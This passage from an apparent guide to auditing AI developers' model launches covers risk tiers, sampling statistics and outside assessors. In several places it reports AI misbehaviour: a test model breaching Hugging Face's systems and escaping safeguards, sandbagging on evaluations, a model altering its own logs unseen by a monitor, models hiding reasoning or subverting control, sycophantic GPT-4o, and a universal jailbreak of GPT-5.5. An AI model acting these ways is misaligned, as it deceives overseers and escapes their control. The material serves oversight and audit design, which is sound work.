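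Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. The first version, from May 2024, also aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A rule like this guards against a problem with the other approaches, which can miss a large change made up of small updates that each look trivial beside the one before. The auditor should therefore compare an update with the last fully tested version.

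Almost every trigger in these documents contains a word like "significant", "substantial" or "plausible", and the developer decides what it means. In doubtful cases at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes the final decision on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. An auditor should ask for the record of those decisions early, because it is in effect a list of borderline cases.

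The rules also change during the year. Anthropic put four new versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. It judged Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold that version 3.0 replaced two weeks later, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too. If the auditor's tiers followed the developer's current definitions, two similar launches could land in different tiers because one was in March and the other in June. The auditor should keep one set of criteria for the whole year and use the developer's version in force at the time only to decide which controls applied.

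A few of Anthropic's 2026 launches show how much a launch's tier depends on the criteria. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but wrote a sabotage risk report for it, as it had promised for frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under the rules above, Opus 4.6 would be a frontier launch because of the doubt about the threshold and the gain in capability. Mythos Preview would enter the frontier tier on its first day of internal use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be listed separately, possibly in different tiers.

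### How tiering goes wrong

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model, although OpenAI had promoted it as better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions. Outsiders therefore got fewer safety results because of a classification they couldn't check. The classification may have been right, and there is no sign that the model was dangerous. In its Preparedness Framework, updated the day after the launch, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", so similar disputes could arise over what counts as major.

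Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. On May 2, OpenAI said its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it had not announced it.

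This update was a minor launch by a capability threshold. Raising its capability rating would have been the wrong response, because the problem had nothing to do with weapons, hacking or self-improvement. Sorting by reach would have moved it to a higher tier because so many people use ChatGPT. The auditor still wouldn't have known what was wrong, but someone would have been more likely to open the file and find the testers' doubts.

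A serious failure can come from a change that isn't a model release. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the bot, separate from the underlying language model. The company said the change was live for 16 hours and made the bot echo extremist posts by users. A launch list compiled from model releases would omit that change, so it would never be assigned to a risk tier. The auditor can find such changes by comparing the list with the log of changes to the code and standing instructions around each model. Any change that could affect what the model refuses or repeats should count as a change of safeguards and go on the list.

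Incentives can also distort the tiers without anyone intending to deceive. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. An audit can create a weaker incentive of the same kind. If teams know the auditor examines frontier launches most closely, they will prefer to place launches in the middle tier, especially those with incomplete files. This is the main reason to have someone outside the release team check the assignments.

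### Risks outside the launch list

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios counts the breach as one of several incidents in which models escaped their safeguards during testing, and reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that this breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

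A model in a test run is not yet in use, so it doesn't count as a launch. The most serious incident of a developer's year could therefore come from a run that isn't on any launch list or in any tier, even if the tier criteria are perfect. This gap probably widens as models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

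The remedy is a second list for training and test runs, with its own controls. OpenAI has begun to describe controls that would suit such a list. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. These reviews should leave dated records, which an auditor could test much like a release sign-off. However, a review at the end of the research stage comes too late to prevent an incident during research.

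OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. That would produce a record for each run. In September 2026 this was still a proposal, with a framework in preparation, so an auditor could not yet record a deviation from it.

The auditor can also work backwards from incidents, looking for the launch or run that caused each one the developer knows about. If an incident has no matching entry, at least one of the lists is incomplete.

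### Testing the tier assignment

Assigning a tier is itself a control, and a mistake can send a dangerous model through the procedures meant for harmless ones. The auditor can test this control by asking a second person to assign tiers to a random sample of launches without seeing the original tiers, then counting the disagreements.

The reviewer should have had no part in the releases or in assigning their original tiers. For each launch, the reviewer receives the written criteria and the facts: test results, compute, tools, safeguards, user numbers, and the dates of first internal and external use. The auditor removes the original tier and any sign of it, such as the name of the committee that approved the release. If the reviewer's tier differs from the original, a third person decides between them without knowing who chose which.

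The most dangerous mistake is to put a frontier launch in a lower tier, so the auditor samples at random from the 56 launches outside the frontier tier. Suppose the reviewer has time for 30 of them. The auditor mixes in the four known frontier launches so that the reviewer can't assume every file belongs in a lower tier. If the reviewer fails to recognise these four, the auditor also learns that the criteria are unclear or the reviewer isn't up to the task. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation because they weren't drawn at random.

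If the reviewer finds no misplaced frontier launch among the 30, the method used earlier for a clean sample gives the upper limit. If there were four misplaced launches among the 56, the probability that all of them fell among the 26 unreviewed ones would be

26/56 × 25/55 × 24/54 × 23/53 = 4.1%.

For three, it would be 9.4%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out four or more but not three. Three extra frontier launches would be a lot for a developer that thinks it had only four. Assigning a tier from a prepared file should take far less time than testing a launch, so the auditor should try to re-tier all 60 launches on a list this short. Sampling makes more sense for a developer with several hundred launches.

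Now suppose that the reviewer does disagree with some of the original tiers, and that the third person sides with the reviewer each time:

| Original tier | Files | Reviewer: frontier | Reviewer: middle | Reviewer: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (all four) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (random) | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Minor (random) | 21 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

The two assignments agree on 26 of the 30 random files, or 87%. But because most launches are minor, two people assigning tiers at random in these proportions would still agree on about 56% of the files.

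The direction of the disagreements matters more than the total. One launch was a tier too high, which wastes some effort. Three were too low, and one of those belonged in the frontier tier. If that rate of one in 30 holds, about two of the 56 launches are frontier launches placed too low, with an upper limit of six at 95% confidence. Before selecting any launches for testing, the auditor should move the one the reviewer found into the frontier tier, then re-tier the 26 that nobody has reviewed.

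The auditor should also ask why the assignments differed. If the original assigner overlooked new tool access, the rule was clear and they misapplied it. If both people read the file carefully and disagreed over "markedly more capable", the rule is too vague, and the auditor should tighten it and reassign every launch. Changing it for the disputed launch alone would bring back the problem of setting tier boundaries after seeing the cases.

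A serious weakness of blind review is that both people work from the same capability tests. If those tests underestimated a model, both will put it in too low a tier and the auditor will count an agreement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety evaluation than in real use, among the problems the company is still researching. Re-tiering can't detect sandbagging from the file, so someone has to retest a few lower-tier models with better methods. Random launch tests in the lower tiers offer a further check. The reviewer may also recognise a famous model from its scores and know how the company treated it. Blinding therefore works best for obscure launches, which are also the most likely to be in the wrong tier unnoticed.

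## Testing every frontier launch

Once the tiers are settled, the auditor uses four of the 25 places to test all four frontier launches and samples randomly from the other 56. The auditor can then tell the board exactly how many of the year's frontier launches were deviations, without adding an upper limit to allow for sampling error.

### Why the auditor doesn't sample this tier

Auditors accept the uncertainty of a sample because examining everything usually costs more than the extra certainty is worth. Under paragraph .07 of the PCAOB's AS 2315, they weigh that cost against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the comparison doesn't justify accepting any uncertainty, they have to examine everything. Paragraph .21 applies similar reasoning to individual items. The auditor should examine every item for which "acceptance of some sampling risk is not justified", such as one that could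 by itself contain as much error as the auditor is willing to tolerate. The auditor then samples from the remaining items.

The PCAOB wrote paragraph .21 for tests of the amounts in an account, and AS 2315 has no matching paragraph for controls. But under AS 1105, auditors may test every occurrence of a control within one stratum. The reasoning in paragraph .21 also suits frontier launches, because there are only four and a mistake about any of them could have very serious consequences.

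Survey statisticians do the same thing for a different reason. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* recommends that surveys of highly skewed populations include the largest units with certainty, in a "take-all stratum". Suppose five firms have revenues of 900, 40, 30, 20 and 10, which add up to 1,000. If a statistician picks two firms at random and scales up, the estimate is at most 175 without the largest firm and at least 2,275 with it. If the statistician still surveys two firms but always includes the largest and picks the other at random, the estimate falls between 940 and 1,060.

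Canada's quarterly survey of company accounts works this way, with a "take-all" stratum that includes every one of the largest enterprises and a sample of medium-sized ones (Bohossian, Daoust and Gauthier, 2009, *The Sample Design of the Quarterly Survey of Financial Statements*). *Simulations using real data* imitates a typical Statistics Canada business survey with one take-all and two "take-some" strata, similar to one frontier tier and two lower ones. The comparison is limited because launches have no agreed measure of risk equivalent to a firm's revenue. The reason to test all four is that missing a failure in any one of them would be unacceptable.

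A tolerable rate above zero makes little sense here. In a tier of four, the deviation rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, so a tolerable rate of 5 or 10 percent has the same effect as zero. To tolerate any failures, the board would have to accept a rate of at least one in four. A company that makes 10,000 payments can tolerate a few unapproved ones because each is small relative to the total, but testing three frontier models properly does not reduce the harm that an untested fourth could cause.

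Some deviations will still be trivial, such as a safety report published a day late. Because the tolerable rate is zero, the auditor has to explain each one to the board.

### Testing one frontier launch

Suppose the developer finished dangerous-capability testing on its largest model on September 4. The release committee approved the model on September 7, staff began using it on September 8, and the public got access on September 22.

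The auditor first establishes exactly what went into use. The evidence should come from the systems that ran the model, because a release team that launched the wrong version would name the one it meant to launch. That evidence should cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions, its tools and its safeguards. If any of these changed between September 8 and September 22, the auditor has two versions to check.

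Next, the auditor checks whether the weights match those the developer tested. The auditor can do this quickly by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the files. Changing a single number in a file changes its code, so identical fingerprints show that the weights are the same. If the fingerprints differ, the auditor needs an explanation. Engineers may have compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, in which case the auditor asks for the record of the compression and evidence that the compressed model behaves the same way. If the team trained the model further on September 5, the test results describe an earlier model, and the launch is a deviation unless the developer's rules allow untested changes of that size.

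The auditor then puts the dates in order. The committee needed the test results when it made its decision, so finishing the tests before release isn't enough. If the committee had met on September 3, it would have approved the model before the tests were complete, even though they finished four days before anyone used the model. If the rules only require tests "before release", the auditor should report this as a weakness in the rules, not a deviation from them.

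The fourth step is to repeat part of an evaluation. Auditors call this reperformance, and the PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly. Suppose the model solved 60 of 200 hacking tasks in the developer's tests. The auditor draws 40 of the tasks at random and has specialists rerun them with the same settings. The auditor should expect about 12 successes, but a model's answers vary and so does the difficulty of the tasks drawn, so anything from about 7 to 17 could easily be chance. A rerun of this size would expose a badly misreported score or a test of the wrong model, but not a true score of 35% reported as 30%.

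The auditor then looks for unresolved objections. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether any deployment went ahead despite documented safety concerns or dissenting views. The committee's minutes only contain objections that reached the committee, so the auditor should start with the testers' own notes and follow each concern forward to see whether it was resolved.

If a tester's objection never reached the committee, that may well be a deviation, but an objection the committee considered and rejected isn't one unless the rules gave the objector a veto. When the team says it fixed a problem, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditor check that the fix addresses the cause and not only the prompts the testers used. For example, if a tester got dangerous instructions out of the model by asking in verse, blocking that one poem doesn't fix the problem.

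Last, the auditor confirms that the safeguards were running from the first request, on every route to the model. A filter may work in the public app but be missing from the service for business customers or from an internal tool. Configuration files show only what engineers intended, so the auditor also looks for evidence that the filter worked, such as requests it blocked on September 8. If it blocked nothing on a busy first day, either the filter was off or no one made a forbidden request.

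### What can still go wrong when every launch passes

Testing all four launches removes sampling risk for this tier, but not nonsampling risk. The PCAOB points out in paragraph .11 of AS 2315, in the wording that applied until December 15, 2026, that an auditor can test every item and still miss an error. The procedure may be wrong for its purpose, or the auditor may look at the error and not recognise it.

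Suppose the developer allowed the model one attempt and 20 minutes per task in the hacking tests. The results were ready on time, the fingerprints match, and the specialists' rerun gives 11 successes out of 40, close to what they expected, so the launch passes. But with ten attempts, better tools and several hours, the model solves 26 of the same 40 tasks. If the developer requires its strictest safeguards for any model that solves more than half, it released this one without safeguards the model needed. The developer still followed the rule that tests must finish before release, and the specialists repeated the original test's weakness because they copied its settings.

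Anthropic's admission about its early evaluations suggests this could easily happen. Companies outside AI have also had poor protection despite good paperwork. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them in a 2017 breach.

Repeating the same weak test on all four launches doesn't help. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. The auditor must separately assess the quality of the tests, including whether the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, which is one of the checks Gomez and colleagues suggest.

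The PCAOB believes that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level, but that seems optimistic for capability tests. An accountant can usually find out what an invoice should have shown, whereas nobody has a correct answer for what a new model can do against which to check the test results.

### Last year's launches and next year's process

If all four of the year's frontier launches pass sound tests, the auditor knows that none of them was a deviation. The board may also want to know whether the release process will work next year, but four passes are much weaker evidence of that.

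The statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, calls a study enumerative if it will guide action on the material studied, and analytic if it will guide action on the process that produced the material. A buyer who samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is doing an enumerative study, while a farmer who compares two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant next year is doing an analytic one. To tell the two apart, Deming imagines examining everything. Examining all the ore would completely answer the buyer's question, within the limits of the method of measurement, but examining every plant in last year's field would not show how the wheat will do next year.

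The same records can serve both purposes. Four sets of minutes are enough to answer the enumerative question of whether the committee approved all four frontier models. They can also help answer the analytic question of whether the board can rely on the committee next year.

An auditor can put a number on the second question only by making a strong assumption: that every frontier launch, past and future, has the same chance *p* of being a deviation, independently of the others. The probability of four passes is then (1 − *p*)⁴, and it falls to 5% when

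*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 52.7%.

At 95% confidence, four passes out of four can't rule out a process that fails on half of its frontier launches. A process that fails on one in five would still get through a year without a failure 41% of the time. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 10%, the developer would need 29 passes in a row. At four launches a year, that would take more than seven years, and the process would have changed substantially by then.

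Independence is also doubtful. The same committee approves every frontier model, so a new chair who cares less about the rules, or a rival's surprise release, could affect several launches at once. Deming argues that no one can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because no one can collect data on future conditions. On that view, even 52.7% is not a safe ceiling after four passes, because it assumes that next year's launches will come from exactly the same process as last year's, and they may not.

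An auditor can still have good reasons for more confidence, but they have to come from knowledge of the process. Deming describes a railway where two years of tests found little connection between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore pellets in each car. Statistical theory couldn't predict that this would continue, but the engineers and accountants used the result because they knew the operation and were confident that it would. An auditor of launches might point out that the committee has the same members and that the release software now blocks any model without an approval on file. A board could reasonably give more weight to such facts than to a fifth pass.

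The auditor should also state the conditions under which the launches passed. When an airline wrote to Deming that nine aircraft would soon have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions", he asked how past tests could cover every condition to come. For launches, these conditions might include how long staff had for testing, how many models they were handling and how capable those models were. If all four models had at least three weeks of testing, the passes are weak evidence of what staff will do with five days.

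The order of the results can also hold information that a pass rate leaves out. Suppose the developer finished its capability tests 21 days before the first frontier launch of the year, 12 days before the second, six before the third and one before the fourth. All four launches pass, but the margin is shrinking. If the order were reversed, the margin would be growing and the pass rate would still be 100%. Deming recommends plotting results in sequence with pencil and paper before calculating anything, which takes about a minute for four launches.

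### Specialists, timing and independence

The main cost is skilled people. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of models as more expensive than audits of the surrounding systems or of governance, because they need scarce safety specialists, dedicated equipment and secure access to the model. They also expect the findings of model audits to go out of date fastest. Their illustrative plan sets aside 100 days for cyber capability tests, which would be 25 days for each of the four launches, and cyber is only one of the areas that a developer tests. A frontier launch can therefore realistically count as one of 25 places only if the specialists who rerun the evaluations have their own budget.

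The people best able to rerun an evaluation are often those who built it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) contain a rule against using them, which presumes that internal auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The Institute also warns of "self-review bias", the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work. An audit team without the necessary skills can solve this problem by hiring an outside provider, but that gives more people access to very sensitive material.

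The auditor must also decide whether to test before or after a launch. An auditor who tests beforehand and finds a missing evaluation on September 7 can warn the committee before anyone uses the model. But if the committee needs the auditor's approval to launch, the auditor becomes part of the release control and can't credibly assess whether that control worked.

The Institute of Internal Auditors bases its rules on who was responsible for an activity, so testing before a launch should not by itself compromise independence. An auditor can report a missing evaluation and leave the decision to the committee, but an auditor who signs the release is doing management's job. If the chief audit executive has a continuing role of that kind, the Institute requires another source of assurance for the area, such as a competent outside firm that reports independently to the board.

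Early testing can also make a control look better than it is. Say the auditor notices on September 6 that nobody has scheduled the committee meeting, mentions it, and the committee meets the next day. The approval is on file before anyone uses the model, so the launch passes. But the control worked only because the auditor stepped in, and the audit file should record that. Otherwise, the board will think the release team is more reliable than it has shown itself to be.

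Testing after launch keeps the roles separate, but it can't prevent harm from that launch, and the evidence may disappear. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which the company had deleted key log data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated. A sensible compromise is to save the fingerprints, configuration and logs automatically on launch day and run the test in the following weeks. If a developer had four frontier launches spread evenly over the year, the auditor would have about 13 weeks to test each one before the next. If it launched frontier models every few weeks, the auditor would have much less time, and staff could repeat a mistake on the next model before the auditor reported it.

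### When the tier outgrows the budget

The auditor can test every frontier launch because there are few of them, but that may change. If frontier status depends on a fixed level of capability, ordinary models will eventually reach it as the technology improves. Suppose the developer still makes 60 launches a year, but the number in the frontier tier starts at four and doubles annually. The auditor with 25 places would have 21 left for the other tiers in the first year, 17 in the second and nine in the third. In the fourth year there would be 32 frontier launches, more than the auditor's 25 places could cover.

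Random sampling would weaken before the audit places ran out. In the third year, if a random sample of nine of the 44 lower-tier launches found no deviations, 11 of the 44, or a quarter, could still have them. A dangerous update wrongly placed in the lower tier would have only about a one in five chance of being selected.

The best answer is a larger budget. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats a budget cut that leaves auditors unable to do their job as a possible threat to their independence, and a flat budget has much the same effect as the number of dangerous launches grows. If more money isn't available, the auditor can narrow the top tier before the year begins, for example by reserving it for models markedly more capable than any the developer has already put into use. Some launches that cross the old threshold would then go untested, though they are no less dangerous than before,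 so the board should approve the change knowing that.

The auditor could also keep the criteria and test a random sample of frontier launches. If it tested 25 of the 32 in the fourth year and all passed, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most one of the other seven was a deviation. That is a fairly strong result, but the sample would use all 25 places and leave the year's other 28 launches untested.

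## Choosing launches by judgment, and how targeting has fared in other inspections

After testing the four frontier launches, the auditor in the invented example has 21 places left for the other 56 launches. It makes sense to keep a few of these for launches the auditor picks by judgment, because the auditor sometimes already knows that a particular launch went badly. Suppose customers complained about a minor update in February, and the developer recorded in its own incident log that the update was at fault. A random draw of 21 would miss that update 62.5% of the time, and the board would reasonably ask why nobody had looked at it. The auditor therefore picks five launches by judgment and draws the other 16 at random.

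### Warning signs worth a place

A known incident is the best reason to pick a launch. Staff may have followed every rule and still released something harmful, so an incident doesn't prove that a control failed, but it is useful for the board to know whether one did. The auditor should also consider other launches that the same cause could have affected. If the February update reached business customers without its filter because of a faulty release script, any other launch that used the script may have the same problem.

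An overridden objection is another good reason to pick a launch. The person who objected may have been wrong, but the rules were under strain at that point. Objections can also come from outside the company. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes one such case. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration. An auditor who saw the same pattern in a middle-tier launch should probably pick it, because the safeguards changed late and no outsider properly checked the version that went live.

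A rushed schedule is the easiest sign to measure. For every launch, the auditor can count the days between the start of capability testing and release. The auditor should compare launches only within the same tier, since two days may be enough for a minor fix but far too little for a model with new tools.

The first launch with a new kind of safeguard also deserves attention, because staff have no practice in checking that safeguard and last year's audit contains no results for it.

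All these signs depend on written records. If a team keeps no notes of its testers' doubts, the auditor will never see an overridden objection in its launch files. The auditor should therefore treat an unusually thin file as a warning sign too.

Picking launches this way can help even if the signs are only moderately good. Suppose three of the 56 launches are deviations. Five launches drawn at random would include at least one deviation about 25% of the time. If each of the auditor's five picks has a 20% chance of being a deviation, independently of the others, the auditor will find at least one 67% of the time. But these picks make the random sample smaller, so a launch that the auditor doesn't pick has a 31% chance of being drawn (16 places for 51 launches), compared with 37.5% if all 21 places were random.

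### A selection that someone else can check

Another person can't repeat a hunch the way they could repeat a random draw, so the auditor makes the picks reviewable by writing down the warning signs before searching for them. The signs include numbers where possible, such as "less than a third of the usual testing time for the tier". The auditor then checks all 56 launches for every sign, because otherwise the search will favour the launches that people in the company still talk about.

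Each pick needs a written reason that is specific enough to turn out wrong. "Seemed risky" can't be wrong. The auditor's five entries might look like this:

| Launch | Tier | Reason for picking it | First thing to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Minor | The incident log traces customer complaints to this update | Whether the safeguards ran on every route to the model |
| May 14 | Middle | A tester asked for another week with the new code tool, and the release lead refused | Whether the responsible body saw the objection |
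| June 19 | Middle | Release came two days after testing began, against a usual 11 | Whether the tests finished before release |
| August 27 | Middle | The developer used a new kind of filter for the first time | Whether logs show the filter working on the first day |
| November 5 | Minor | The file holds a release date and almost nothing else | Whether anyone ran the tests at all |

A second reviewer then receives the same records and list of signs, but not the first auditor's picks, and chooses five launches. If the two lists share three launches, the reviewers argue about the other four candidates and settle on two. They also write down why they rejected the rest, so that if one of those launches causes harm the following year, the board can see whether the reasoning was sensible at the time. If the two lists hardly overlap, the signs are probably too vague.

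Auditors with thousands of pages to search will want AI agents to help. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI used agents because they had only six days on site and too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A cautious auditor would use agents to find passages and have a person read each one before deciding on the launch. Someone should also read a few of the files in which the agents found nothing.

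The developer should have no say in the selection. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, an inspected audit firm has no opportunity to limit or influence which audits the inspectors choose. Similarly, the developer hands over the records of all 60 launches, learns which ones the auditor selected only after the list is final, and can't offer a substitute. The auditor finalizes the launches chosen by judgment before making the random draw, then requests all the files together so that a launch team can't tell whether it is under suspicion.

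An engineer may know about a problem that isn't in any record, so the auditor should follow up tips from staff but keep the source's name out of the file that managers can read. Management can also suggest launches to audit, as long as its suggestions don't take places the auditor wanted for other launches.

### Blind spots and learned avoidance

An auditor who picks launches by judgment mostly finds the kinds of failure they already expect. If they believe that haste causes deviations, they will pick rushed launches, find deviations in some of them, and become more convinced. Unhurried launches may fail just as often, but the auditor will not have checked them, so only a random sample that includes them can correct the belief.

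OpenAI has a similar difficulty when it tests models. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often builds fixed tests after identifying a failure, then uses them to track that failure in later models. Such tests can't cover every situation, so OpenAI also studies how models behave in real use and has AI agents search for new kinds of misbehaviour.

The wording of a sign also affects which launches an auditor picks. Testers' doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have led an auditor to pick it only if the auditor counted vague unease as an objection, rather than looking only for formal objections.

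Judging auditors by how many deviations they find would make the problem worse. They would pick launches with obviously missing paperwork over those where a failure would be harder to prove and more dangerous.

Staff can also learn which launches the auditor skips. Suppose that for two years the auditor has picked every launch with less than three days of testing, and in the third year teams start to allow four. The audit may have led to a real improvement, but a team can also record an earlier start date and test no longer than before. If the auditor looks for written objections, managers may encourage testers to raise doubts aloud instead, and then the release committee loses the information too. This is perhaps the most harmful form of avoidance, because the audit makes the release process less safe.

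The auditor can reduce avoidance by using records that launch teams don't control. For example, logs from the computers that ran the tests give a start date that is hard to alter. The auditor can also change some of the signs each year and keep the exact cut-offs secret. Because 16 places are filled at random, a team that learns all the signs can still expect a test.

It is worse for the people under audit to know the selections in advance than to guess them well. In 2017 it emerged that six people at KPMG, a Big Four audit firm, had improperly received word of coming inspections from a PCAOB employee, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. KPMG staff used the information to revise audit files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating in training exams. An internal auditor at an AI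 developer shares offices and software with the people under audit, so the selections could leak without bribery or theft. Copies of the records made automatically on launch day would at least expose later changes.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors. The agreements are a current example of selection by judgment, although they concern models and training runs more than launches.

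METR, one of the four, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR sets its own priorities within that run, subject to the agreed access and safety arrangements. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and OpenAI's monitoring records.

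In an audit, the run would count as a specific item, chosen for its size. The choice is sensible because new dangerous behaviour may well appear first in the largest run. METR could also sample transcripts at random from within the run. If it drew 300 and none showed misaligned behaviour, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the run's transcripts did. In a run with a million transcripts, that could still be about 10,000. The result would not extend to the second-largest run, because auditors may not project results from a specific item to other items.

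An auditor can learn more about other models from finding a problem than from finding none. Suppose METR found that OpenAI's monitor had missed a model altering its own logs. If the same monitor watched four other runs, OpenAI would know that the monitor had the same gap in all of them and that it should check each one. METR still couldn't say how often models in those runs had altered their logs. A clean result would reveal much less about the other runs, because they may reward different behaviour.

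Generalising about even a single model may be hard. OpenAI describes how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question, and warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Surprisingly, in one of its recent studies, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still somewhat useful, because models that scored better on them also tended to behave better in use.

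Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo will assess four claims about selected models:

- training did not give the models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
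- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One clear attempt would disprove the third claim. Finding no attempt would support it only for the models and periods that Apollo examined, and only if the fourth claim is also true. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence.

The agreements give OpenAI more influence over selection than an inspected audit firm has. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo must agree on the models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest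 candidates. Mother Jones found that OpenAI, in a footnote to its announcement, describes METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements fall well short of this. She says no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are credible and their work is valuable, but agrees that Altman has not yet fulfilled his promise.

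A developer's influence over which models are audited may matter fairly little for findings about those models, since a serious flaw is serious whoever picked the model. It matters much more when those findings are used to infer something about models that weren't chosen. Even a well-intentioned company may offer the models it understands best, and those could be the least likely to surprise an assessor.

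Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so the public report will leave out even its worst finding if that finding concerns one of them. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

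Transluce will, however, publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor of launches should do the same, because a board that reads "no deviations in the five launches picked" would want to know if the developer had refused to hand over the records of a sixth.

The other work is less like a launch test. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to examine in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study would come closest to an audit of the release process, and it would again matter which releases Transluce examined and who chose them.

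### Risk-based and random inspections of audit firms

Auditors of AI developers have almost no track record to show whether targeting works. The PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies, has a much longer one because it can review only some of each firm's audits.

For years the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) chose which audits to inspect at large firms mainly by risk. Jeanette Franzel, then a board member, said in 2017 that this was meant to make firms correct known weaknesses while keeping the number of inspections manageable, according to the publication CFO. She also said the approach had limits, because the PCAOB wanted a result it could generalise to all of a firm's audits. It had asked statisticians to help estimate overall deficiency rates. Random selections would also make inspections harder to predict, and would help the PCAOB check its own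 risk analysis and follow trends over time.

The PCAOB now generally uses both methods. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The inspectors chose some audits for their risk, emphasizing regional banks, companies involved in mergers and technology companies with complicated revenue. They chose others by less predictable methods, including random selection.

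In 39% of the audits it reviewed across all firms, the PCAOB found at least one deficiency so serious that it believed the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rate was 20% for the Big Four and 61% for firms inspected every three years that don't belong to a global network. Some of these figures were still estimates when the staff published them.

The 39% deficiency rate can't be applied to all audits. The PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* states that the audits selected for review do "not constitute a representative sample of the firm's total population of issuer audits". Inspectors chose many of them because they expected problems, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the combined figure can't show by how much.

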